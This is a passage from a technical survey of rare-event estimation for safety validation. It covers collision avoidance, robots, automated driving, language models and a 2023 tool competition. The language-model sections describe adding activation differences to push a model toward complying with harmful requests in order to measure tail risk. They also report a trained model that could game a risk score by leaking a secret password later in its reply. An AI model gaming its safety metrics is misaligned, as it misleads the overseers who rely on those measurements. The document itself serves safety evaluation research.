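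Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. They searched for near mid-air collisions and found them in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 encounters between three. In some of the three-aircraft cases, all the aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and the same instruction, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of this flaw and were working on it.

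The 18 percent does not measure risk, because the algorithm chose the pilots' manoeuvres to cause trouble. A conventional study of a later prototype simulated about 6 million encounters and estimated the probability of a near collision at 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ for the older system, TCAS.

Lee and colleagues also searched for cases where only one of the two systems fails. From 2,700 starting encounters, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS did. These counts favor ACAS X, as the conventional result did, but the size of the difference depends on the search algorithm as well as on the systems.

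Bayesian methods search with a surrogate, a fast statistical model of how the system responds to each condition. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses a Gaussian process, which also gives the uncertainty of each prediction, to find failures and then estimate p by importance sampling. For systems with random outcomes, it divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights. This estimate converges to the true value but is biased for any finite number of runs.

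Generative models can produce many different failures instead of one. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains a diffusion model, the kind of network used to generate images, to draw failing runs in roughly the proportions in which they occur. The model matched the true distribution of failures better than earlier methods on problems with up to 1,200 dimensions. But like a predictor, such a model can miss some kinds of failure. When *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) trained a single model on four traffic scenarios, the scenario with the most failures dominated the training data and the model missed other kinds. The remedy was to train a separate model for each scenario.

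### Steering the whole run

When failures depend on what happens during a run, estimating p requires altering the model's behaviour at every step. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) trains a neural network to set the altered distribution of actions or disturbances in each state. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) also treats the environment as an adversary and learns to approximate the zero-variance measure.

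These methods can work with a simulator whose transition probabilities are unknown. The probability of a run is a product of disturbance probabilities, which the tester specified, and transition probabilities, which are the same in the original and the altered model. The transition probabilities cancel in the likelihood ratio, leaving

L(run) = product over all steps of (original probability of the disturbance / altered probability of the disturbance)

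If the policy is stochastic, the tester can treat its actions in the same way, using the policy's own action probabilities as the originals.

Corso and colleagues tested their method on a pendulum that a simple rule keeps upright against random pushes. The pendulum falls left or right within 20 steps with probability 1.96 × 10⁻⁵. With 50,000 runs and a single network, the estimates were on average 51 percent too low, yet their standard deviation over ten repetitions was only 2 percent of that probability. The network had learned to push in only one direction, so every repetition missed about half of the failures.

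With two networks, the average error was −4 percent. After each batch, the algorithm assigns every run to the network most likely to have produced it and updates each network only with its own runs, so one comes to produce falls to the left and the other falls to the right. Including the original distribution in the mixture did not help. Even if all 50,000 runs had been drawn from it, they would have contained only about one fall.

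Delecki and colleagues later replaced this training procedure with one that keeps a set of runs and gradually moves it towards the distribution of failures:

1. Simulate new runs under the current network.
2. Compare the weight of each new run with that of an old one. The new run always replaces the old one if its weight is higher, and otherwise does so with a probability equal to the ratio of the two weights.
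3. Fit the network to the resulting set and repeat.

For this purpose, the weights include a smooth measure of how close the run came to failure, because otherwise nearly all early runs would have weight zero. The final estimate uses the ordinary weights.

They compared four methods with 50,000 runs each and repeated every experiment ten times. The table gives the average error relative to p and its standard deviation for three of their four systems:

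| | Pendulum | Aircraft collision avoidance | F-16 ground avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True p | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Plain simulation | −39% ± 99% | +30% ± 55% | +39% ± 88% |
| Cross-entropy, same alteration in every state | −54% ± 5% | −18% ± 50% | +63% ± 175% |
| Corso's method | −41% ± 28% | −91% ± 10% | −91% ± 45% |
| Delecki's method | −4% ± 6% | −5% ± 27% | +6% ± 10% |

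Cross-entropy gave the most consistent wrong answer because, like the single network, it sampled falls in only one direction. The reference value for the pendulum comes from 10 million plain runs with about 200 falls, so it is uncertain by about 7 percent. An average error of −4 percent therefore can't be distinguished from zero. The controllers under test are simpler than a large neural network, and Corso and colleagues report that their approach failed when the disturbance had many dimensions.

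### Learned robots in 2025 and 2026

He, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied a learned risk score to a four-legged robot walking over simulated bumps and hollows in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*. At each step, the simulator chooses one of 10,000 terrain shapes. If any shape's risk score exceeds 0.3, the simulator normally chooses in proportion to the scores, mixed with 1 percent uniform sampling. Otherwise it chooses uniformly.

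The estimated failure probability was 3.58 × 10⁻⁴ for the original policy and 1.47 × 10⁻⁴ after six rounds of retraining, based on about 120,000 runs each. The retrained system also switches between the old and new policies according to the risk score. In 119,920 matched runs, the original policy failed at least 681 times, compared with about 43 failures expected from plain simulation. The score made failures at least about 16 times as common, but the gain in precision also depends on how much the weights vary.

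The 1 percent of uniform sampling limits the weight much less than it would over whole runs, because it applies to each step. Each step can multiply the weight by up to 100, so the limit for a 30-step run is 10⁶⁰. He and colleagues therefore include a guard that turns off the biased sampling depending on the run's accumulated weight.

Another weakness is that the same score guides retraining, switching between policies, and evaluation. Retraining tends to remove failures with high scores, so the remaining failures are more likely to be ones the score fails to flag, which the evaluation samples less often. The second estimate is therefore more likely than the first to be too low without any sign of the error, though uniform sampling at low scores reduces this risk.

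*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) starts with a set of initial conditions from which a system should stay safe and uses a Gaussian process to find the parts where failure seems likely. It then samples from a mixture of these parts and the original distribution. The mixture limits the importance weights, which makes it possible to prove an upper bound on the failure probability p at a stated confidence. If the bound rests on this limit alone, however, the number of runs still grows with 1/p.

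He and colleagues also ran 50 weighted trials of a real robot arm placing a banana on a plate. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.2 percent (interval 6.2 to 16.7) to 3.7 percent (1.3 to 6.6). The effective sample size was only 12.4, but the first interval is narrower than 50 unweighted trials would typically give, because the sampling favoured failures. However, that interval comes from resampling the same 50 trials, so it can't account for a heavily weighted failure that didn't occur among them.

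Other recent methods for real robots estimate average performance. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) is limited to 100 trials and uses a surrogate model to choose which camera position, table height and object position to test next. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated trials with a few real ones, and its confidence intervals for real-world performance are valid for a finite number of trials. Neither removes the 1/p barrier for rare failures on hardware. If the simulator doesn't reproduce a failure, the failure must occur in the real trials before any of these methods can count it.

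## Do these methods work for driving systems and language models?

Nobody can represent an automated car or a large language model as a Markov chain small enough to solve. The car's environment includes other drivers, whose behaviour has to be learned from data. A language model can compute the probability of every word it writes, but it can write too many texts to enumerate, and deciding which of them count as failures is itself difficult.

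### Driving: the randomness is in the traffic

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, simulated six cars on a 2-kilometre stretch of highway in California, one of them under test. The cars' starting positions and speeds are random, as is the driving style of the other five. To model driving styles, they trained several neural networks to imitate drivers in traffic videos, then fitted a normal distribution to the 404 numbers in each network's last layer. Each draw from this distribution gives a driving style. A run counts as dangerous if the time to collision falls below a threshold such as 0.14 seconds.

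Importance sampling changes only the traffic, so the car under test can remain a black box. O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to fit the altered traffic. Few early runs were dangerous enough to learn from, so they treated the worst 1 percent of runs in each round as failures until those runs reached the actual failure threshold. The resulting traffic boxed in the car under test, and the cars behind it drove 20 percent faster.

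When a run uses about 500 random numbers, small shifts in each can together make the weights vary widely. Shifting the mean of each of 404 independent normal variables by a tenth of its standard deviation makes the average squared weight e^(404 × 0.01), or about 57. Shifts of a fifth make it about ten million. Unless the shifts also make failure far more common, the variation in the weights cancels any gain. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore allowed each mean to move by at most 0.01.

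Their estimates for a car without cameras, with standard errors and in units of 10⁻⁵, were:

| Method | 0.14 s | 0.15 s | 0.19 s | 0.20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 1.3 million runs | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 8.1 ± 0.8 | 133 ± 3 | 186 ± 4 |
| Plain, 100,000 runs | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 10 ± 3 | 132 ± 12 | 185 ± 14 |
| Importance sampling, 100,000 runs | 2.0 ± 0.9 | 6.6 ± 1.5 | 108 ± 10 | 164 ± 14 |

In the reported results, importance sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain simulation. The gain in precision was smaller and disappeared at 0.20 seconds. Fitting the altered traffic distribution took 500,000 runs. If plain simulation had used all 600,000 runs, its standard error at 0.14 seconds would have been about 0.45, half that of importance sampling.

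The method helped more with a car that steers by camera, whose runs take 15 times as long. Fitting used only 20,000 runs. At the strictest threshold, the standard error from 50,000 further runs was 40 percent of that of plain sampling.

The method seems to miss some failures. At 0.19 seconds its estimate was 2.5 standard errors below the reference, and for the camera car all four estimates were below the plain ones. This could be chance, since the thresholds share the same runs. But the learned starting conditions had only half the variance of the original ones. They came from a family of distributions that allows weights with infinite variance if the car can fail from starts near the edge of the range.

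Long drives add a further difficulty because each altered decision multiplies the weight by another factor. Feng and colleagues (2023), in a *Nature* paper on dense reinforcement learning, addressed this by altering only the critical moments. They removed the uneventful stretches from the training data and joined the rest, so that a neural network could learn when another car should make a dangerous manoeuvre. They tested a real automated vehicle on test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and reported that the evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense reinforcement learning to test environments that adapt to the vehicle.

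Much recent work, such as the diffusion-based failure samplers of 2025, looks for dangerous situations without estimating how often they occur. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes scenario-based testing as a way to evaluate vehicles in representative and safety-critical situations instead of by mileage alone.

### The estimate belongs to the traffic model

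Even a perfect simulation estimates the crash probability only for the traffic it models. O'Kelly and colleagues accept that this estimate is meaningful only if the model of road conditions and drivers can be learned from data. Crashes depend on rare behaviour, for which ordinary traffic videos contain the least data.

Suppose a crash requires two drivers to cut in sharply at the same time, and each real driver cuts in sharply three times as often as the modelled one. If the drivers act independently, the real crash probability is nine times the estimate. The confidence interval doesn't reflect this error, and more runs only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

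Analysts can at least measure how sensitive the result is to the traffic model by reweighting the same runs for a second model, as with interval Markov chains. This works only for behaviour that the sampled runs include. The guarantee for driving therefore holds only asymptotically, as the number of runs grows, and only under the assumed traffic model.

### A language model is a stochastic policy

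A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. The model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the program draws one according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The result is a Markov chain with known transition probabilities but an enormous state space. With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, there are about 10¹¹⁷ texts of 25 tokens.

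In tests of language models, randomness comes from the prompt and from token sampling. Some developers remove the sampling randomness by always taking the most probable token, but this can hide failures, as it did for the Crazy Climber agent. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to get around their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when it always took the most probable token. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests received at least one harmful answer.

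A second language model judged the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of the requests. An estimate of a very small probability may therefore measure the judge's error rate.

To estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a fixed request, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling:

1. They compute the average difference between the model's internal activations on unsafe and safe examples. Adding this difference while the model writes makes it more likely to comply.
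2. At each token, they mix the altered model's probabilities with the original ones.
3. After a set number of tokens, they switch to the original model, so later tokens add nothing to the weight.
4. They use cross-entropy to choose the strength of the change, the mixing share and the switching point.

As with the four-legged robot, mixing at every step puts only a loose upper limit on the weight. If the original model makes up half of the mixture, that limit is about 10³⁰ after 100 tokens.

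With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. The comparison left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answer, so it provides little evidence of accuracy for probabilities well below 10⁻⁴. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹², and rewording the request raised it to 1.5 × 10⁻³. The first estimate may be far too low if the altered model rarely writes some kinds of harmful answer.

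*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) changes the model's weights instead of its activations, and it warns of the same problem. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the altered model with a random walk through complete texts, which moves towards those that score high on the property of interest. Its experiments cover the readability of simple stories, not safety failures. All these methods offer at most an asymptotic guarantee, for a given prompt and judge.

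### Rare prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the opposite case, in which the model always takes the most probable token and only the prompt is random. They drew the tokens of each prompt independently from simple distributions, such as strings of capital letters after "He screamed". The task was to estimate how often a given token would be the model's next choice. They picked tokens whose probabilities, measured from 4.3 billion plain samples, were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model.

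Researchers have tried two forms of importance sampling on language models. The gradient method raises the probability of the tokens that most increase the target's score, separately for each position in the prompt. The random-walk method changes one token at a time and moves towards whole prompts with a high target score, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

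The alternative uses ordinary prompts instead of searching for failing ones. It records the model's last internal activations for 65,000 of them and splits each activation into two parts, one along a direction that matters for the target token and one containing the rest. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which gives 4.3 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. When both parts contribute equally to the event, the method needs only about 1/√p samples. A simpler method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

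The table converts their results into typical errors. A factor of 5 means the estimate was typically about five times too high or too low.

| Method | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Normal distribution | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, gradient | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

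Importance sampling did better, and the random walk was the best method on the largest model. But the reported errors are smaller than a user would see in practice. Many raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton first corrected each method's results using a fit to the known answers, which a user with a real problem would not have.

Wu and Hilton still see promise in using activations, because importance sampling has to find a failing prompt. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. The recombination method assumes independence, so it has no guarantee of accuracy even with unlimited samples, whereas uncorrected importance sampling has one for the stated distribution of prompts. With many more samples, the recombination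 method improved and then levelled off, still behind importance sampling.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) ran the same benchmark without the correction and added a form of adaptive splitting that copies and perturbs activations instead of runs. The splitting score is the margin by which the target token beats all others. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and recombination tended to overestimate their probabilities. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

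When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting beat recombination on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and tied with it on the 2-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. The reference values are uncertain. For a probability of 10⁻⁹, even 4.3 billion samples contain only about four hits, which gives a relative error of about 48 percent.

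Splitting here depends on a distribution that Parulekar and Liu fitted to the activations, and it may explore some activations that don't correspond to any text. They call the method an estimate of risk, not a certification. Their tests covered models of up to four layers, so the results don't show how well the method works on current systems.

### Forecasting the worst prompt in deployment

A developer may test a few thousand prompts before releasing a model and then receive billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the small test to forecast how dangerous the worst of those later prompts will be. For each test prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour. These probabilities are informative even if no answer in the test showed it.

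Extreme value theory describes the largest values in big samples, whose distribution approaches one of three shapes under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for the score −log(−log p), where p is the elicitation probability. The logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score then falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher ones.

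For example, suppose that 1 percent of prompts have an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and 0.1 percent have one above 10⁻⁴. The worst prompt in 100 then has a probability of about 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 about 10⁻⁴, so the size of the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast is therefore 10^(−2.67), or about 0.002, for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 0.017 for the worst in 100,000.

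In the main test, another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues used a test set of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a specific harmful sentence among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a lognormal fit to all the scores. The forecasts were within one order of magnitude 72 percent of the time. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

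The forecasts were much better in a more realistic test, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. In this test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or more answers per prompt and searched them for key information. However, 100 to 500 answers per prompt are enough to detect only fairly large probabilities, so the test provides little evidence about very rare behaviour.

The method underestimated the worst prompt in 34 percent of the main forecasts, while the lognormal fit did so in 72 percent. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains that the method tends to overestimate because the highest test score is usually rarer than its rank suggests, which makes the fitted line too steep.

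They also identify two reasons the forecast may be too low. The true curve may bend upwards beyond the test data, or the test set may lack a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 10,000 is of that kind, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90 percent chance of including none, but 100,000 prompts in deployment would include about ten. As with the hazard machine's power surge, nothing in the test data would then show that such prompts exist.

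This weakness also appears with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used toxic messages from a collection of real chats to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. Their forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. Jones and colleagues had generated their prompts for each substance from a single instruction, which probably made them more uniform than real users' prompts.

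Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probabilities and extreme value theory to predict the worst case. Their forecast worked well, but it went from a test of 2,300 prompts to a new set of only about 5,400, so it barely tested extrapolation.

The guarantee for such a forecast holds only if the tail has the assumed shape and the test prompts represent later ones. Jones and colleagues left uncertainty estimates for future work and didn't test what happens when the kinds of prompts change. Their deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the test, but a real one may be a million times larger.

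Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its highest scores follow the line. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. On the toxic messages, a gentler version reduced it 3.2-fold. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. To check for this, they sampled 8,064 longer replies per model. Before training, 388 replies leaked the password, 170 of them only after the first token, and no replies leaked it after training.

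## How do the tools compare with each other and with exact computation?

A numerical model checker solves one equation per state, so its computing time depends on the number of states and hardly at all on how rare failure is. If the hazard count rises with probability 0.01 instead of 0.1, the failure probability falls from 1.86 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.06 × 10⁻¹⁴. Plain simulation then needs 17.5 million times as many runs, but the checker still solves seven equations.

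Rarity affects when value iteration can safely stop. The gap between the lower and upper bounds must be small relative to p, because on this chain a gap of 10⁻⁶ would be far larger than p.

### Where the crossover lies

Barbot and colleagues ran PRISM's numerical method and their own importance sampling tool, COSMOS, on the same two models, using one 2.6 GHz processor with 48 GB of memory. The running times for COSMOS include solving the reduced chain.

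| Model | States | Failure probability | PRISM | COSMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two queues, limit 500 | 251,001 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹² | 126 s | 168 s |
| Two queues, limit 1,000 | 1 million | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁵ | 860 s | 376 s |
| Two queues, limit 5,000 | 25 million | 7.1 × 10⁻¹³⁰ | over 12 h | 4,160 s |
| 5 walkers | 750,000 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 s | 14 s |
| 6 walkers | 11 million | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² | 127 s | 58 s |
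| 7 walkers | 170 million | 2.9 × 10⁻¹² | 2,248 s | 189 s |
| 8 walkers | 2 billion | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | out of memory | 1,727 s |

Adding a seventh walker makes failure 2.6 times more likely, but PRISM takes 18 times as long because the model has 15 times as many states. With eight walkers, PRISM runs out of memory, because one list with an 8-byte number per state takes 16 GB and the solver needs more than one.

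Simulation becomes faster than exact computation between 250,000 and 1 million states for the queues, and between 750,000 and 11 million for the walkers. The crossover point also depends on the required precision. For the queues with a limit of 1,000, the width of COSMOS's confidence interval is about 9 percent of the estimate. Making the interval ten times narrower would take a hundred times as many runs, or about seven hours, while PRISM computes a far more precise answer in 14 minutes.

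With a neural policy, the crossover between exact and statistical checking comes at much smaller models, because the exact checker has to query the network while it builds the chain. Gross and Spieker's collision check took 22 minutes for 15,625 states. At that rate, a million states would take almost a day.

### Exploring only part of the state space

Partial exploration falls between sampling and exact computation. The tool builds only some of the states and solves the resulting smaller model twice. Treating every unexplored state as safe gives a lower bound on the failure probability, and treating every unexplored state as a failure gives an upper bound. These bounds have no sampling error.

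For the hazard count, a tool that explores the counts from 0 to 6 gets a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound equal to the probability of ever reaching 7, which is 1.67 × 10⁻⁶, or nine times p. It has to explore 7 as well to get a useful answer, although only one run in 598,000 reaches it.

*Of Cores* (2019) studies such regions, which it calls cores. A core is a set of states that a run leaves with probability below some ε. The paper uses cores to bound the result for the whole system, and notes that a certain part of the state space is unavoidable for any given precision. When failure is rare, ε has to be well below p, so the core must include states that almost no run visits. Choosing states by how often runs visit them is then inefficient.

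It is better to choose states by how much they contribute to the rare event. *STAMINA* (2019) describes a tool for chains with infinitely many states. The tool first drops unlikely states without regard to the property, then expands the remaining region towards states that matter for the property until the bounds are tight enough.

*Analysis of Markov Jump Processes under Terminal Constraints* (2020) uses the rare event from the beginning. In one test, two independent counters each gain 20 units on average, and the probability that both reach at least 64 is 1.86 × 10⁻²⁹. Without prior knowledge, a reasonable model would have 160 × 160 = 25,600 states, but 20 percent of them account for more than 99.6 percent of the probability of reaching the target. The method computed lower bounds using between 1,154 and 3,898 states.

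Partial exploration also works for models with unresolved choices. *Continuous-Time Markov Decisions based on Partial Exploration* (2018) constructs a pessimistic and an optimistic model whose values bracket the true value. The upper bound holds for every scheduler, and checking a sample of schedulers can't ensure this. In *Playing Games with your PET* (2024), Meggendorfer and Weininger extended their partial exploration tool to games, in which two opponents make the choices.

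### The 2023 tool competition

The main comparison of rare-event tools comes from the QComp 2023 competition, on which Andriushchenko and colleagues reported. Five tools took part:

- DFTRES uses importance sampling, with the Path-ZVA method.
- FIG and MODES use importance splitting and can derive the score from the model.
- STORMDFTRES uses splitting for fault trees without repairs.
- RAGTIMER explores part of the state space of chemical reaction networks and reports a lower bound.

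The comparison covered seven models and ten properties, and the simulators ran for 1, 5, 10 and 30 minutes on each property they supported. The table shows the 30-minute results for nine properties. It omits the tenth, which is the first row's property without the deadline and has almost the same probability. Each estimate has the same power of ten as the reference value unless the table gives another, and a dash means that the tool didn't support the problem.

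| Problem | Reference value | DFTRES | FIG | MODES | RAGTIMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue overflows before it empties, with a deadline | 9.23 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.2 ± 0.0003 | 9.2 ± 0.2 | 9.3 ± 0.1 | – |
| Queue overflows at any time before the deadline | 9.00 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 ± 0.5 | 9.1 ± 2 | 9.1 ± 0.3 | – |
| Long-run share of time in overflow | 5.64 × 10⁻¹¹ | failed | 5.5 ± 0.2 | – | – |
| Seven queues, non-exponential timing | ≈ 7.57 × 10⁻¹⁵ | – | 8.8 ± 3 | 8.3 ± 0.4 | – |
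| Two chemical reactions | 3.06 × 10⁻⁷ | – | – | 3.0 ± 0.03 | ≥ 3.0 |
| Six chemical reactions | 1.70 × 10⁻⁷ | – | – | 1.8 ± 0.08 | ≥ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Eight chemical reactions | ≈ 1.20 × 10⁻⁶ | – | – | 1.7 ± 0.05 | ≥ 2.3 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| Fault tree of a computer system | 2.20 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 ± 0.001 | 2.2 ± 0.05 | 2.2 ± 0.05 | – |
| Fault tree of an avionics system | 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 ± 0.1 | 0.89 ± 0.2 | 0.97 ± 0.07 | – |

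On the first problem, DFTRES's interval was more than 300 times narrower than those of the splitting tools, but on the second, its estimate was a seventh of the true value, which lay outside its interval. The shorter runs were no better. After five minutes, DFTRES reported (8.6 ± 1) × 10⁻⁹, a tenth of the true value, with an apparent precision of 12 percent.

The second problem lets the queue empty and refill before the deadline, which makes an overflow about 98 times as likely as in the first. The error probably arises because the altered model pushes runs towards an early overflow and rarely samples overflows that happen after many ordinary busy periods. The interval was also wider in the 30-minute experiment than in the 5-minute one, which can happen when a longer experiment starts to include rare runs with large weights.

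RAGTIMER's lower bound was nearly exact for two reactions, about 60 billion times too low for six, and lower still for eight. The bounds for six and eight reactions are valid but useless. RAGTIMER collects failing paths and adds variations of them, so its bound stays far below p if it misses the paths that account for most of p.

For eight reactions, the MODES interval after 30 minutes starts at about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, well above the reference value of 1.20 × 10⁻⁶. The reference is itself a statistical estimate, so it isn't clear which one is wrong.

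FIG and MODES used plain simulation on both fault trees because the dominant failures there take only a few steps, which kept the tools from deriving a useful score. On the computer system, DFTRES's interval was 50 times narrower than that of plain simulation, which would need about 2,500 times as many runs to match it. On the avionics system, MODES with plain simulation was slightly more precise than DFTRES. STORMDFTRES supported only the fault trees and gave (2.2 ± 0.03) × 10⁻⁴ and (1.1 ± 0.08) × 10⁻⁵.

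The competition probably makes the tools look more accurate than they would be for an ordinary user. Each tool could run with default settings or with custom commands for the problem. If the two results differed by more than 15 percent, the organisers reported the one closer to the true value, which a user who doesn't know that value can't do. Nearly all the FIG and MODES results for queues and chemical reactions came from custom commands. Andriushchenko and colleagues call for research on choosing the right algorithm automatically.

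### Later comparisons

A more recent competition report, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025), covers stochastic models with continuous and hybrid states. It introduces three new tools and a benchmark for water distribution networks, and simplifies existing benchmarks so that more tools can be compared directly.

*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* compares 13 scores within MODES for rare events with non-exponential timing. It tests each score with four settings of the splitting algorithm, only one of which appears in the earlier table. On the larger fault tree, with a score that ignores timers, redrawing the timers narrowed the interval relative to the estimate under all four settings, by factors ranging from 3 to 35.

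Exact methods for non-exponential timing are less developed. Dengler and colleagues note that most of them either restrict the model, for example to one non-exponential timer per state, or suffer from state-space explosion when many timers are active.

*Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and Petri, 2026) removes most of these restrictions. The tool divides the possible values of each timer into intervals and draws an interval at random. It treats the exact value within the interval as an unresolved choice. The result is an MDP whose lowest and highest failure probabilities bound the true one.

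For a file server that must process a number of requests without its queue overflowing, the bounds were 0.331 and 0.348 and took 2.3 seconds to compute. Simulation gave 0.340. For a queue that holds 100 jobs, with ten intervals per timer, the bounds on one probability were 0 and 0.263, even though the MDP had 3.3 million states.

The bounds are too wide for rare events. In a small model with two timers, intervals with a probability of 0.01 each gave an error of about 0.005. Halving the interval probability to 0.005 quadrupled the number of states to 325,565. If the same pattern continued, an error of 10⁻⁷ would take about 2 × 10¹⁴ states. Using finer intervals only where they matter could reduce this number. The tool also stops value iteration when the absolute change falls to 10⁻⁶, though D'Argenio and colleagues plan to replace this rule with a sound one.

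### Which method fits which system

The table compares what each method requires and provides. "Exact" here means either guaranteed coverage for any number of runs or no sampling error.

| Method | Needs transition probabilities | Needs only a simulator that can save and restart states | Non-exponential timing | Unresolved choices | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model checking | yes, for every state | no | restricted models or wide bounds | yes | exact, with a sound stopping rule |
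| Partial exploration | yes, for explored states | no | rarely | yes | exact |
| Plain simulation | no | yes, even without restarts | yes | by sampling schedulers | exact |
| Importance sampling | yes, for the steps it alters | no | possible, but hard to automate | by sampling schedulers | asymptotic |
| Importance sampling with a proven reduced chain | yes | no | no | no | exact |
| Importance splitting | no | yes, plus a score | yes | by sampling schedulers | asymptotic |
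| Search for the most likely failure | yes, for the disturbances | no | yes | yes, as part of the search | none |

For models with up to about a million states and exponential timing, exact computation is usually the best choice because it covers every scheduler and avoids doubts about weights or scores. For larger models, partial exploration is worth trying first if failures come from a small set of states.

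Importance sampling needs the probability of every random event that it alters. If a commercial simulator generates traffic without revealing the probabilities, the tester can alter only the starting conditions or the actions of a stochastic policy.

Importance splitting requires copying the complete state of a run, including the policy's memory and the positions of all objects. If the copies keep the random seed that the simulator fixed at the start, they all continue identically. A physical robot can't be copied in the middle of a fall, so splitting works only in simulation.

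Splitting also needs some randomness to remain after the copying. Suppose a deterministic policy controls a robot in a deterministic simulator and only the starting pose is random. The pose then determines whether the robot falls, so all copies of a run end the same way and splitting provides no more information than plain simulation. The same is true of a language model that always picks the most probable token, because the prompt determines the whole answer. In both cases, testers have to change how they choose the starting conditions, either by sampling dangerous ones more often or by making small random changes to those that came close to failure.

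Splitting also can't help with a failure that happens in a single random step, like the hazard machine's power surge, but importance sampling can if the analyst knows that surges exist and how probable they are.
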